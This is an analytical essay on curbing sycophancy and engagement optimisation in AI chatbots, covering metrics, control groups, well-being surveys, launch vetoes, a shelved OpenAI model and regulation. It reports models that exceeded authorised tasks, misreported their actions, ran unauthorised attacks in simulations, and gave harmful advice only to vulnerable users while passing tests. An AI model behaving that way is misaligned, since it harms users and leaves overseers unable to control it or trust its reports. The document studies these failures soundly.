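Guardrail metrics change the launch test, but each one a company adds makes a false alarm more likely. If it checks 20 independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless update will trip at least one 64% of the time. Managers would soon get used to overruling them. If the test has too few users, a real harm can pass because the change isn't statistically significant. A company would do better with a few guardrails and enough data to make them reliable.

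A long-run control group reveals harms that take months to appear. The company keeps a small random group of users on the old version, as Google did with its search ads, and compares them with everyone else much later. If a product has a billion users, a control group of 0.1% contains a million people. If about 60% of people were still using the product after a year, comparing two groups of that size could detect a difference in retention as small as 0.2 percentage points.

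The people in the control group would miss a year of improvements, perhaps including safety fixes, and the company would have to keep an old model running for them. The company could instead give them the new model without one of its new traits, such as its extra warmth. That would also isolate the effect of the trait, which a comparison of two whole models can't do.

Such a test could show whether flattery raises or lowers retention over months. Since high retention can also be a sign of dependence, the company would need to ask both groups how they were doing.

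### Asking people later whether it helped

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, an August 2026 position paper by Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, proposes doing so. Days or weeks after a conversation, companies would ask willing users whether they regretted a decision or had made progress towards a goal. Established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale could help in larger studies.

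Companies could start by using the answers to compare versions before a launch. If 2% of people replied to questions about a million conversations, that would make 20,000 answers, which is plenty for comparing two versions but useless for scoring every reply. Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to turn later outcomes into a training signal:

- Score each reply for habits that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone live with uncertainty. This is the cheapest method, but researchers would have to check that the habits lead to better outcomes.
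- Train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. YouTube did something similar when it predicted viewers' survey answers.
- Compare whole conversations by what happened afterwards. This is the most direct method and the slowest.

Their example is a person who keeps asking whether someone's ambiguous messages mean romantic interest. Replying "They're probably just busy" is reasonable once, but repeating it every few days for two months can keep the person from facing the obvious. Nobody rating a single reply would penalise it.

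Companies might learn something new from the measure. Anderson and colleagues cite Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who found that people readily followed personal advice from AI but were no better off for it, a result that thumbs-up ratings would not have revealed.

The paper discusses several of the proposal's obvious problems. Few users answer follow-up questions, and those who do are not representative. Asking about someone's marriage a month later is intrusive. A company that trains for well-being has to decide what well-being is, and some users will find the result preachy. Anderson and colleagues would therefore make this an optional mode. Users could choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks with them or challenges them, and they could overrule it.

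Making the mode optional answers the charge of paternalism, but the people who most enjoy flattery may be the least likely to choose the mode. If only a few people chose it, a company that divided compute by usage would have a reason to give little to the team behind it. To keep the new measure, the company would need a different budget rule.

### Tests and teams that can stop a launch

A sycophancy test can block a launch if the company sets a limit beforehand and holds to it. The test has to be large enough to detect small increases. If the rate of unjustified agreement rose from 5% to 6%, a test with 1,000 questions per model would probably miss it, because chance alone produces differences of about one point. With 10,000 questions, the same rise would be clear.

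Each new version also has to be compared with the same baseline. If each version may be one point worse than the last, the score could worsen by ten points over ten updates. Anderson and colleagues recommend running the same tests after every major update, which would reveal gradual drift if the company kept the early scores as its baseline.

Once a test is published, engineers could train a model to disagree on the test's questions and flatter people elsewhere, or make it colder without making it more honest. Williams and colleagues trained models that gave harmful advice only to vulnerable users, and those models passed standard sycophancy tests. So a company would need some questions that the training team never sees, including ones that describe a user who wants to be flattered.

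A lab could give the team that judges behaviour a veto, because people notice things that tests miss. A veto could have stopped OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025. But it would give a small group a lot of power over many colleagues' work, and those colleagues would lobby the group. If the team depended on the same managers as those colleagues for compute and promotions, it might rarely dare to use its veto.

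OpenAI gives its safety advisers less power than that. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities, and the company's leaders can approve or reject the advice. A board committee oversees the leaders. A workable compromise for model behaviour might let executives overrule the team only if they give written reasons, so that a later inquiry could see who made the decision and why.

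### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI does sometimes hold back a model because of test results. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

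The company gave up something customers wanted, a model that was expected to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Jain said the model had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Persistence is a character trait that a revenue metric could easily reward, because businesses pay for finished tasks.

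The news also came at a bad time for OpenAI, a day before its annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited the company for the decision but objected that a private business with strong financial reasons to release its best model shouldn't be the one deciding.

He also pointed to a weakness in the standard, which is that a new model can be no worse than the last one and still be worrying. The UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models.

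We don't know whether OpenAI had any usage results for GPT-6.1 Astra, so it may not have had to weigh a safety test against a favourable A/B test like the one in April 2025. Its loss was also limited, since it said it would build later versions on the same base model. And a model that exceeds its instructions can delete a customer's files, which would be bad for business, while flattery seldom leads to that kind of complaint. The case is good evidence that a behavioural test can outweigh a release date at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that a sycophancy test would.

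### Legal limits on designing for engagement

Governments could push companies towards these changes, but the laws passed so far mostly regulate what a chatbot discloses and how it responds to a crisis. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People in the trial by OpenAI and MIT used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average, so a similar rule would not have affected most of them.

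An early version of the California bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 that would have barred providers of humanlike chatbots from making addiction, dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Such a rule would easily apply to the instructions that told xAI's companion Ani to be extremely jealous. It would be harder to apply to a model that learned to flatter because users gave it thumbs up, since nobody had set out to make people dependent. The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. It bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but a slightly too agreeable chatbot would rarely cause enough harm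 to any one person.

Regulators can also demand information. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from engagement. Orders like this could cover more than a ban on particular features would, because the answers are in documents outsiders never see, such as lists of reward signals, launch decisions and compute budgets. A law requiring companies to keep those records would make it much easier to tell whether a usage metric had changed a model.
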